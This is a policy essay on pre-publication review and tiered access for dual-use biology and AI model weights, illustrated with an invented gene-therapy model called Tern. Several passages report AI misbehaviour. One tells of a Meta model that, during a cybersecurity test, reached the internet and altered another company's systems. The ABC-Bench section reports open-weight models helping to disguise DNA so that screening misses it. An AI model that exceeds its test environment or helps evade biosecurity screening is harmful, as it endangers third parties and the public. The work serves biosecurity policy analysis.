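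A few years later, a team at the University of Alberta assembled an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox poses little threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination eradicated in the 1970s. The team hoped to develop a better vaccine, but critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after the journal's committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. One of the scientists had already told a WHO committee about the result, and the press had reported it. As with H5N1, refusing to publish could have kept only the details secret. American funding rules did not apply to the project either, since a drug company had paid for it and the work took place in Canada.

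Cryptographers had tried a voluntary system decades earlier. In the 1970s academics began to publish research on codes, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send relevant manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse them. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented.

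This arrangement had one advantage over NSABB's: its reviewers were among the world's leading experts on the subject. But they worked for an agency with an obvious interest in secrecy, so researchers had reason to doubt its neutrality. Cryptographers who declined to take part or worked in other countries could publish as before. Open research continued to grow, and strong encryption is now built into ordinary phones and web browsers. It is hard to say whether the review ever kept a damaging result out of print, since a success would have left little public trace.

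### What journals catch

Government boards never review most biology papers, so journals are often the last check. At a scientific meeting in Denver in February 2003, 32 journal editors issued a statement on security. Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research* that they urged colleagues to set up ways of reviewing sensitive manuscripts and to remove dangerous information. They also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to verify the work, and these aims conflict whenever the dangerous part is the method. The editors accepted that some papers should be changed or rejected, but said they could not capture the dangerous information "with lists or definitions."

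Nobody knows how many papers journals have changed or refused on security grounds since then, because no one collects such figures across journals, according to the National Academies. One partial figure comes from *Nature*, which sent six papers for technical assessment in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none on security grounds. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* mentions several occasions on which an editor persuaded authors to cut or alter details, but gives no total. Few manuscripts reached NSABB between 2005 and 2012. Some people took this as a sign that dangerous papers are rare, while others suspected that scientists and editors were failing to recognize them. Either would produce a low count, so the available figures cannot show which explanation is right.

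Another approach is to search the literature for papers that might have deserved a review. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, did this for bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before peer review. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter, based on American and international lists of dangerous agents and techniques, narrowed these to 2,361. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored each of the 1,000 most recent three times, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and five covered sensitive technical detail. The team flagged every preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

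It flagged 232 of the 1,000 scored preprints. Thirteen of those reached the threshold in all three groups of criteria. If the 1,361 preprints that the team filtered but did not score were flagged at the same rate, the total flagged would be about 550, or roughly 1 per cent of the whole collection.

That figure is an estimate of how many preprints touch on sensitive subjects, and the number of dangerous ones is probably much smaller. The threshold for flagging a paper was low. In one example from the model's instructions, a study gets 3 out of 5 for enhancing a pathogen, which would be enough to flag it, although its title describes only a comparison of how H5N1 strains from humans, cattle and mountain lions spread in hamsters. One flagged paper, on a bat coronavirus, had a legitimate public health purpose and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

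The scores also depended heavily on the model. When the team gave the same 1,000 preprints to gpt-oss-120b, the average score across all criteria fell from 1.16 to 0.19. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs, and on a standard measure of consistency, none of the 17 criteria reached the level usually required for reliable conclusions. No large panel of human experts checked the results, and the team did not look at the methods sections, where the most sensitive details would normally be. Preprints that the keyword filter had excluded scored close to zero, which suggests that the method can at least separate sensitive subjects from the rest of biology.

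The study therefore cannot show that journals are missing dangerous papers. Its stronger point is that journal review can come too late. Sharma and colleagues write that bioRxiv's screening favours speed over detailed risk assessment. If a journal later asks for a passage to be cut, the preprint containing it is already public. They suggest that authors declare sensitive content when they upload a paper, which would move the check earlier but still rely on authors recognizing the problem. Review by journals alone would be even weaker for AI models, because a company can put its weights on a public website without any editor's approval, while biologists still need journals for their careers.

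### When holding back worked

The biggest factor was whether the information had already spread. The California team could keep a sequence private because the team had not yet shared it. With H5N1, two laboratories on different continents had similar results, one of the scientists had already spoken in public, and health officials in several countries had a good claim to the details. The horsepox result was also known before it was published. A laboratory can still keep its method secret after the result is known, but other laboratories then know the goal is achievable and can look for their own method.

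Holding back results also worked better when the useful part of the work could be separated from the dangerous part. Doctors could act on a warning about a new toxin without knowing its sequence. But most NSABB members came to believe that knowing the H5N1 mutations might help with surveillance, so in their view redaction could harm public health as well as academic freedom.

Restricted circulation failed mainly because no institution existed to run it. In December 2011 the US government had expert reviewers and cooperative authors, and both journals were willing to consider the plan, but no government office had the legal power and staff to vet readers in other countries. AI companies are better placed to restrict access because they can offer approved users a hosted model. They can also stagger a release, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it held back the largest version of its GPT-2 model for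 some months, though this helps only until a competitor publishes a comparable model.

A delay is most useful when the people imposing it know what they are waiting for. The California scientists were worried about the lack of an antidote, so evidence that existing antidotes worked gave them a reason to reconsider. The flu researchers who stopped work for 60 days had a vaguer aim, to allow time for discussion, and they extended the pause until they judged conditions in some countries good enough to resume. An AI company that delays its weights could say in advance what it is waiting for, such as a fix for software that the model has learned to attack. Otherwise it may release the same weights later with the same risk.

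## The case for reviewing high-risk weights before they are published

A company can announce a model, demonstrate it to reporters and publish its test scores without releasing the weights. That gives reviewers a clearer point of control than they had with Fouchier's flu paper, whose main result was already public. Barring a theft or a leak, a refusal can keep the model out of other people's hands until the company uploads the weights, after which nobody can get them back. Supporters of review therefore argue that outside scrutiny should come just before the upload.

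Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that laboratories should give weight to this irreversibility when they are deeply uncertain about the risks, which favours waiting. Even if most models are harmless, a few weeks of checking might be worth the delay if it would catch even one that could help start a pandemic. But waiting can also do permanent harm, since a later release cannot help a patient who died before a treatment arrived. The argument therefore supports short reviews of the few models that could do very great harm much more than it supports long reviews of ordinary ones.

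An attacker who designs a virus on a computer still has to make it, so some scientists would rather put the check at the companies that make DNA to order. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, support such checks but think they are not enough. When they wrote, no country legally required these companies to screen orders, and a skilled group might not need to order from them.

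### From company committees to a legal power to refuse

Supporters of review disagree about who should have the final word. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) adapt the seven experimental effects in biology's dual-use policy to language models. For example, "changing which hosts a pathogen infects" becomes the falling cost of models, which lets more people misuse them. They recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, and independent testers who try to provoke unintended harm. Developers would publish the results alongside the model but wouldn't need anyone's approval to release it.

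Their list is too broad to pick out models for review. Almost every language model has become cheaper to copy and adapt, whereas the biologists' category was meant to cover a small part of their field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the policy could not be enforced through research funding in AI, but they still think the label would be useful because it would show that politicians take the technology's effects on society seriously.

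Wasil and colleagues recommend that each laboratory set up a "Catastrophic Risk Review Board" from its safety and security teams, and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risk before it publishes research or shares a model. Laboratories would also keep findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamps could let researchers prove later that they were first, giving them one less reason to rush to publish. A company could adopt these measures without waiting for a law, but the board's members would work for a business that often profits from releasing models. A voluntary board also would not restrain the developers who cause the most concern. Wasil and colleagues warn that even if nine in ten groups were very careful, the least careful tenth might be the most likely to release a powerful model.

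Bloomfield and colleagues see this as a reason to legislate. They argue that voluntary checks will fall short because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, model developers often know little about biosecurity, and no standard method of assessment exists. They want a US federal agency to be able to order an independent evaluation of certain advanced biological models before release, and to impose safety measures if necessary. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with federal grants. Drug regulation offers a precedent, since the Food and Drug Administration requires the human trials behind a drug approval to meet ethical standards, whoever funds the trials.

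MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes a similar case for general-purpose models. As of August 2026, the US government's voluntary review programme apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this makes no sense, and uses Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, the company's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that a business decision to publish weights should not exempt the new model from tests that the old one would have to pass. He would also ban models that fail, and enforce the ban through the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them.

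Critics say such tests are pointless because anyone can strip the safeguards from open weights. The better answer to this objection is that reviewers should try to remove the safeguards themselves before testing the weights. MacCarthy answers that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation (training a new model on another's outputs). That is only a partial answer, because a company that hosts a model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer.

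The most convincing case combines these proposals. The company's board would examine a model first, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, and an agency with legal powers would then review the riskiest ones, including general-purpose models. Bloomfield and colleagues leave much of the procedure to officials, but the rules used in biology can supply many of the missing details.

### What sets off a review

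Tern is an invented model that a small biotechnology company has trained, with private money, to design the shells of harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. The company used much less computing power than the makers of leading chatbots, but its training data included its own unpublished measurements of how changes to a virus affect its ability to escape the immune system. It wants to publish the weights so that hospitals and universities can build on them. The risk, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe, is that a model that can design a harmless virus for gene therapy might also help someone design a harmful one that gets past a vaccine.

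Bloomfield and colleagues would review any model trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ calculations. They would also review models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people can get, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. Tern falls far below the computing threshold, but its immune-escape measurements would probably count as sensitive data.

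The main answer to the complaint that review would hold up harmless models is to set narrow criteria for which models need it. The field was small when Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, with 90 biological models from 60 publications in the most complete database they could find. They wanted to review only a narrow set of models, and they expected that no existing model would pose a substantial risk on the tests they had in mind.

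These triggers would miss many general-purpose models, because biological sequences may form little or none of a chatbot's training data. An interviewee told TIME that reviewers should, at a minimum, check both highly capable language models and biological design tools for pandemic-level risks. Bloomfield and colleagues would let regulators widen the definition, for example to models that can run laboratory experiments by themselves. For a chatbot, a trigger based on what the model can do makes more sense than one based on what it was trained on. The developer would have to test for dangerous abilities during training and notify the agency if the model exceeded a set score.

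### What the developer hands over

The company behind Tern would describe the training data, the intended uses and the people who would benefit from open weights. It would report how the model performed on tests of dangerous abilities, compare it with models that are already public, and propose how to release it. Reviewers need a way to check these claims. The Center for Health Security (2024), the Johns Hopkins institute where several of Bloomfield's co-authors work, urged the US AI Safety Institute to develop a standard set of tests for dangerous biological abilities. The center also wanted ways to verify that safeguards work, and tools that detect highly sensitive data in a training set.

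A thorough dossier would itself be dangerous, because a thief could learn from it what the model can do, how testers brought out its worst abilities and which data mattered most. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) address a closely related problem in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. They wrote it for the Meselson Center, a part of the research organization RAND that studies biological threats and must decide which of its findings are safe to publish.

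Under the RAND framework, the lead scientist fills in a short form with the project proposal. If the project is unlikely to produce hazardous information, one "no" makes most of the form unnecessary. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the start, and the scientist repeats both before publication in case the work has produced something unexpected. The short form usually takes less than half an hour and the longer one about an hour. The research team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the scores into one of four recommendations:

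- publish as normal
- publish without the hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data
- share the results only with selected people who need them
- do not do the research

If an agency handled Tern's dossier this way, the company would state in its first filing only that the model had met a trigger and which abilities the company had tested. The full results would stay on the company's secure computers, where reviewers would read them and query the model, so nobody would have to make another copy of the weights. The agency would later publish its decision and general reasons, but not the details of the tests. Limiting copies matters because, as one expert warned Atanda and colleagues, information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when officials share it only with those who need to know.

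The tests can also be made less hazardous by using stand-ins for the most dangerous tasks, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest. Evaluators might test whether an AI-controlled laboratory can make a harmless virus rather than a deadly one. A written account of this test would be less useful to an attacker, though success with a harmless virus would not prove that the system could make a dangerous one.

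The RAND framework suits Tern's dossier better than Tern itself, because it covers hazardous information, not technologies. It is also a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Its grid is crude for rare disasters, because it puts a 1 per cent chance of misuse in the same band as a 0.01 per cent chance, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. Atanda and colleagues advise special care with events that are unlikely but grave, and a pandemic caused by a misused model would probably be one.

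### Who reviews

Tern's reviewers would need to understand virology, machine learning and how attackers work, and few people know all three. Those who do often help build the models. *AI and biosecurity* has ten authors, three of whom also helped create Evo, a genome model that the article uses to illustrate the risks of publishing weights. They disclosed this, but they would have to step aside if Evo came up for review. In such a small field, strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude many of the best-qualified reviewers.

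Companies have reason to prefer inside reviewers, who already know the model and can keep secrets. The RAND framework lets managers consult a board of inside and outside experts on difficult cases while making the final decision themselves. This works for a research centre judging its own reports, but it would be too weak for Tern, where managers who expect to profit from the release could overrule the board.

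For Tern, the agency would do better to choose and pay the reviewers itself. It would exclude anyone who had worked on the model, held shares in the company, or worked for a direct competitor and so might gain from a delay. It would include scientists from outside government as well as security officials, because the cryptographers of the 1980s had reason to distrust a review run by an intelligence agency.

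Standard automated tests could ease the shortage of reviewers by clearing the simple cases, leaving people to study models that score near a threshold. Experts would still have to write and update the tests. If an agency still could not find enough reviewers, it should narrow the criteria that trigger a review and examine fewer models more thoroughly, because a long queue would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

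### Which attackers they assume

Whether Tern is dangerous depends on who downloads it. A beginner might be unable to use its designs, while an experienced virologist with a laboratory might need only a little help. Reviewers therefore have to decide which attackers they are worried about before they can interpret a test.

AI companies have been inconsistent in describing who might misuse their models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic, a company that builds coding models, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote only of "terrorists" or "low-skilled" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing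 on the subject, although they have the least control over their models after release.

The taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table shows each attribute's lowest and highest tiers, along with one of the paper's worked examples, a radicalized graduate researcher in microbiology.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Graduate researcher |
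|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types requests into an existing app | Makes breakthroughs in AI | Can run and control a model |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Mastery | Some expertise, can plan an approach |
| Organization | One person or a small cluster | A lasting institution | Works alone |
| Equipment | Whatever the public can get | Large permanent facilities | Shared university laboratory |
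| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Under $1,000 |
| Time | Less than a day | More than six months | One to six months |

A researcher with this profile already knows the basic biology, so a quiz on virology would reveal little about how much the model helps. The paper recommends testing how much the model helps with planning, using participants who have a doctorate or similar expertise.

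Money also makes a large difference. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million (in 2026 dollars) on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. If reviewers considered only cheap plots, they could approve weights that a group like Aum would know how to exploit.

The tiers are harder to apply than they look. The paper describes the graduate researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, yet puts this person in a tier for people who can run their own models. That difference in skill is important when the weights are open. Reviewers who consider only one profile can also miss cooperation between attackers. For Tern, they should consider the lone researcher, a well-funded team able to fine-tune the weights, and the case where the team publishes its altered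 version and the researcher downloads it.

Developers would record their assumed attackers before testing, so they could not choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results. Medical researchers register their plans in advance for a similar reason. The paper also proposes independent audits and a public registry of profiles and results. The registry would help reviewers compare models, but it would also show attackers which threats nobody had tested for, so its keepers would have to leave out some details.

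### What they can decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to set the thresholds for concern in advance, based for instance on the share of steps in making a virus that AI has fully automated. Models would be open by default, and officials would restrict one only if the results justified it. Measurable thresholds would avoid a problem that Grinbaum and Adomaitis found in earlier biosecurity guidelines. Scientists were supposed to consider events that were "highly unlikely but still credible", but biologists had little idea how to apply such language in the laboratory.

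Tern's reviewers would have five main options, and the results of the tests would decide between them.

| What reviewers find about Tern (invented) | Decision |
|---|---|
| Even after fine-tuning, it adds little to what public models can already do | Publish the weights |
| The danger comes from the company's private measurements, and a version trained without them still designs good therapies | Publish that weaker version |
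| DNA companies could learn to recognize its harmful designs, but need six months to update their screening | Delay the weights until they have done so |
| The useful and dangerous abilities are inseparable, but the company can spot harmful requests | Host the model and keep the weights private |
| The model could help cause a pandemic, and nobody can reliably tell harmful requests from legitimate ones | Withhold the model |

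Evo shows why reviewers should be wary of a weaker version of a model. Before publishing the weights, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from the training data. Within weeks of publication, other scientists had fine-tuned Evo on data about viruses that infect humans. Those viruses belonged to a benign family, but the work showed that people who download a model can restore at least some of what its developer left out, at much less cost than training a new one.

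The dangerous ability might be harder to restore in Tern's weaker version, because outsiders do not have the company's measurements. If testers fine-tune that version on all the relevant public data and still cannot restore the ability, the agency could let the company publish the weaker weights and offer the full model online to approved users. That decision would be sound only while the measurements stayed private. If the company later published them in a journal, anyone with the skill to fine-tune the weights could try to restore the ability. The agency would therefore need to attach conditions to the data as well as the model. Both Bloomfield and colleagues and the Center for Health Security call for rules on sharing sensitive biological data.

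### Deadlines and appeals

Bloomfield and colleagues ask for fast reviews and enough funding to carry them out, but they set no time limit. Experience in biology suggests that leaving one out is risky. Atanda and colleagues write that slow and opaque procedures made earlier US biosecurity guidance hard to carry out, and that few projects went through review as a result. Delay also hurts some developers more than others. Large companies can afford compliance departments, but Grinbaum and Adomaitis fear that less established researchers would struggle to meet strict requirements.

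For Tern, the agency might allow itself two weeks to decide whether the model needed a full review and 90 days to complete one, as in US biology policy. If the company could publish automatically once a deadline passed, an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through by accident, and nobody could correct the mistake. If the company had to keep waiting, officials could block a model by doing nothing. A better rule would send an overdue case to a named senior official, who would have to decide within a few days and give reasons.

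The company should also be able to appeal to people who had no part in the original decision. Tern's weights would stay private during the appeal, because a ruling for the agency would mean little if they were already public. The company could challenge the test results, offer evidence that similar models were available, or submit a safer version. Without an appeal, reviewers would have an incentive to be too cautious, since the public would blame them for a disaster but might never hear about a treatment they had delayed. A decision to delay or withhold the weights should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the agency can show that the danger remains.

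## The case for tiered access to weights, data and findings

Supporters of tiered access want reviewers to distinguish between users. If reviewers could only publish or withhold Tern, the invented gene-therapy model, they would have to treat a hospital that wants to use it the same as a stranger who might misuse it. Supporters also think secrecy harms safety. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Toby Shevlane's summary of his own research, warns that outsiders who cannot study a model cannot learn enough about it to help make it safe.

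A developer can set access tiers for four things: use of a hosted model, copies of its weights, its training data, and findings about what AI tools can do. The tiers have to be set together, because open access to one can defeat restrictions on another. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) point out that a competent user with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. Tern took fairly little computing power to train, so restricting its weights while publishing its code and data would have provided almost no protection.

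### Using a model without holding it

In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane says that to offer a model safely, a developer must restrict what people can do with it and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Open weights fail the second requirement because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model. A developer that hosts a model can also set different limits for different customers.

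Carter and Butchello apply this idea to biological AI tools, drawing on interviews and a workshop with specialists. They sort tools into four risk levels. For tools above the lowest level, they ask less of people who use a tool through an API than of people who take a copy.

| Risk of the tool | Example | Who may use it online | Who may hold a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
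| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Anyone | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same users, if they have a reason to need the tool | The same users, if a specific project requires it |

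Tern closely matches the example at level 3, so any hospital with a verifiable affiliation could use it online. But Carter and Butchello also count new laboratory data as a reason to raise a tool's level, and Tern was trained on the company's own measurements. That could move it to level 4, where a hospital that wanted a copy would need a specific project.

To prove an affiliation, a user might only have to confirm an email address and belong to a relevant institution. A user who must give a reason might also have to show government identification and a publication record. For a specific project, the host would check grant documents or contact a colleague. These checks are still lighter than those of DNA companies, which often require signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer before they fill an order for a dangerous sequence.

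The host also keeps logs and watches for unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in requests or a request for designs related to a dangerous pathogen. It can then question the user or refuse the request. Carter and Butchello concede that many of these monitoring methods are still underdeveloped.

Hosting a model can make it available to people who can't run open weights themselves. A small clinic may lack the specialist software and expensive hardware to run a model, but it can use a website. Google DeepMind offers both kinds of access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Anyone can use a version online, and people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights.

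A hosted tier fails when a user lies about a project, lends an account to someone else or words a dangerous request so that the filters miss it. The host can then close the account and improve the filters, but it cannot take back answers it has already given. A thief who stole the weights would do more lasting damage, so the host also needs good security.

### Which abilities to restrict

A general-purpose model has many abilities, and a person who needs one may have no legitimate use for another. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *ABC-Bench* that abilities be restricted separately. They tested eight AI models on three tasks related to making DNA: designing fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguising fragments so that DNA companies' screening would miss them, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot that joins fragments. They would suppress the second ability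 for everyone and offer tiered access to the other two.

This division makes sense because biologists routinely join DNA fragments, while few people have a good reason to evade screening. Those few include researchers who test screening systems for weaknesses, so a complete ban would hinder some defensive work.

The proposal builds on NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), which recommended a managed access platform for biological design tools. According to Liu and colleagues, that earlier approach would keep particularly risky abilities out of widely available models but let accredited researchers use them. A hosted service can do this by checking who each user is. The research organization Biohub already has a version of this system. Its *Request for Research Access* lets platform users apply to work with restricted keywords or sequences, and a review can take up to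 30 days.

Developers who release weights openly cannot limit their use to accredited biologists. Three closed models refused every attempt at the screening task, but two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, mostly complied. They scored 0.57 and 0.44 out of 1, with partial credit, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. The humans may have done worse than they would in their own laboratories, because they had to write code instead of using their usual design tools. Even so, people can already download two models with some of this ability, so suppressing it "across the board" would now mean keeping it out of future models.

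### Copies of the weights

Özcan and colleagues propose keeping most models open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered a clear scientific benefit, credentialed researchers could download its weights through a verified-access programme. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the raw weights out of reach. If no arrangement was safe enough, the developer would not release the model.

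The thresholds do not exist yet. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want government AI safety institutes to develop them, along with standard tests based on specific threats. For the verified downloads, they point to medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which give data only to trusted users who meet security standards. They acknowledge that applying this principle to AI would take careful new design.

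In 2023, Meta approved researchers case by case to download LLaMA, but the model leaked after about a week. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that someone posted a BitTorrent link to it on the forum 4chan on 3 March. Copies spread quickly, and CyberScoop found a proposal to add such a link on the GitHub page of Meta's own research team. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had kept their newest models behind an app or an API.

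In a June letter to Meta, members of the U.S. Senate (2023) asked how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. By then, no policy change could restore tiered access to LLaMA.

LLaMA's leak does not prove that every gated download will fail. Many hobbyists wanted a model like it, whereas a dozen laboratories under strict contracts might keep a specialist model private for years. But the risk grows with each copy, and a single leak lets anyone copy the file, even if every other recipient keeps their word. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking or losing the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent with 20 recipients and above 99 per cent with 500.

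A disloyal user of a hosted model has no weights to pass on. They can misuse their own account or share the password, but the host can close that account without affecting anyone else's. They could also distill the model into a weaker imitation, but that is slower than copying weights, and the host might notice.

Contracts help only a little. Carter and Butchello recommend that licences for the two riskiest levels forbid any further sharing, and that recipients sign an agreement instead of clicking a box. If the developer could trace a leak, it could sue the person responsible, but it could not recover the file. They also mention a technical alternative, in which researchers work with the weights on protected computers that prevent downloading. This should be the normal arrangement for tools at levels 3 and 4, with downloads allowed only as an exception for a handful of recipients.

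### Training data

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties if its model never learned the most dangerous material. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting the data a model needs to learn it. The paper argues that computing power and code are widely available, while biological data are expensive and require expertise to produce. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data, although this result doesn't show whether such gaps last.

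Bloomfield and colleagues sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from the data. From level 2 upwards, each level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed | Logs, limits on bulk downloads |
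| 2 | Host range, stability and similar traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify a copy |
| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance in viruses likely to infect people | Approved uses | Secure research environment |
| 4 | How variants of potential human pandemic viruses become more transmissible, virulent or evasive than known natural strains | Users screened in advance | Facial recognition, records of where data came from |

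Most biological data would be at level 0. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would use a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and someone would check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY gives researchers access to health records in England this way. Existing trusted research environments were not built for large AI training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one with enough computing power. Small laboratories could use it too.

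Researchers could not take the weights of models they trained on highly hazardous data out of the secure environment, so a decision about the data would determine in advance whether anyone could publish the weights. For other models, controlling the data might make publishing the weights safer, as with the weaker version of Tern.

The scheme has a large gap because it covers only new data, not data that is already public. It also restricts measurements of what viruses do more tightly than genetic sequences alone, because Bloomfield and colleagues expect the measurements to teach a model more about dangerous traits. They admit they have not settled whether this is true, and some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and multiply. If such models keep improving, much of the important data will be in the scheme's lower levels or already public.

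Data can leak once they leave the host's computers, just as weights can. Officials might trace a leak through hidden marks in each copy, but these marks do not yet reliably survive editing or laboratory work. Warnings about unusual downloads are also unreliable until the host knows what normal use looks like.

Some of the administrative systems needed for tiered access already exist for medical data. ImmPort, an immunology database, sends scientists who want controlled clinical data to a separate system. Before downloading anything, they must prove their identity, have their request reviewed by federal employees, and sign an agreement. A standard NIH agreement covers everyone on a project, including trainees, contractors and the institution's head of information technology. EBRC (2026), an engineering biology consortium, argues in a memo that such controls would make it safe to open up federal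 biological data. EBRC also gives a new reason to coordinate the controls, because AI models can combine data from many separate collections.

These systems can also be slow and unfair. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees sometimes take months to consider a request for genetic data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write precise rules for both public and privately funded laboratories. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and an independent body would hear appeals.

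Tern's case shows why the rules need to be precise. Level 3 covers immune evasion in viruses from families "likely to infect humans", which seems to include the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. But the examples for that level refer to families that cause disease in people. Tern could reasonably assign its measurements to level 3 or to a lower level. The rules would also need an exception for emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when doctors and vaccine makers need data immediately.

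### Findings

The best working example of tiered access involves findings about AI tools. In late 2023, a team at Microsoft found in computer tests that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, that DNA companies' screening systems failed to recognize. The team followed a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers keep a new flaw secret until there is a fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and others to improve the screening. The team withheld its results until companies had widely adopted the improvements.

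The researchers then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full disclosure so that other scientists could repeat the work, and others wanted restraint. Wittmann and colleagues published the study in *Science* in October 2025, but made the sensitive data and code available only through tiered access managed by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. The tiers range from low-risk summaries to the software itself.

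A researcher who wants the restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Before receiving anything, approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The arrangement provides for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

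IBBIS thus does the job that no institution would take on for the H5N1 papers. Its task was easier because the authors supported the restrictions and paid for them, *Science* agreed to them in advance, and most readers could understand the result without the code. The withheld material should also become less dangerous as screening improves, whereas a powerful model's weights may become easier to misuse as computers get cheaper.

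Approved users still receive copies, so one of them could leak the material just as someone leaked LLaMA. Probably far fewer people want this code than wanted LLaMA, which lowers the risk. Microsoft's account shows that authors, a journal and a nonprofit can set up such a system, but the company's own researchers designed the system, and it is too new to show how well it prevents leaks.

The cost of restricting access may discourage others. Carter and Butchello interviewed an unnamed small organization that had a very similar study. It expected to spend staff time checking each user and possibly pay lawyers to draft agreements and deal with export controls. Carter and Butchello also found that most journals and many funders expect authors to make data and tools openly available, so a team that restricts its material may have fewer places to publish.

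### Deciding who gets in

All of these schemes need someone to judge who is a legitimate user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* gives this job to regulators, who would sort users by purpose into learning, exploration and frontier work. Regulators have less reason than a company to approve a paying customer, but users can easily invent a purpose. Affiliation is easier to check, which is probably why Carter and Butchello start with it.

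Granting access based on affiliation favours people at rich, established institutions. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about scientists at new or poorly funded organizations, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge the evidence. Foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government. Some researchers might refuse to identify themselves for fear that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

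The same checks can let the wrong person through. The radicalized microbiology researcher described earlier as an example attacker would have a university email address, a supervisor and perhaps some publications. That researcher could probably pass the checks for level 3 and might even have a real project that met the test for level 4. If the tier offered hosted use, the host would have a record of the researcher's queries and a chance to step in, but the researcher could run a downloaded model privately.

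## The case for publishing weights without prior approval

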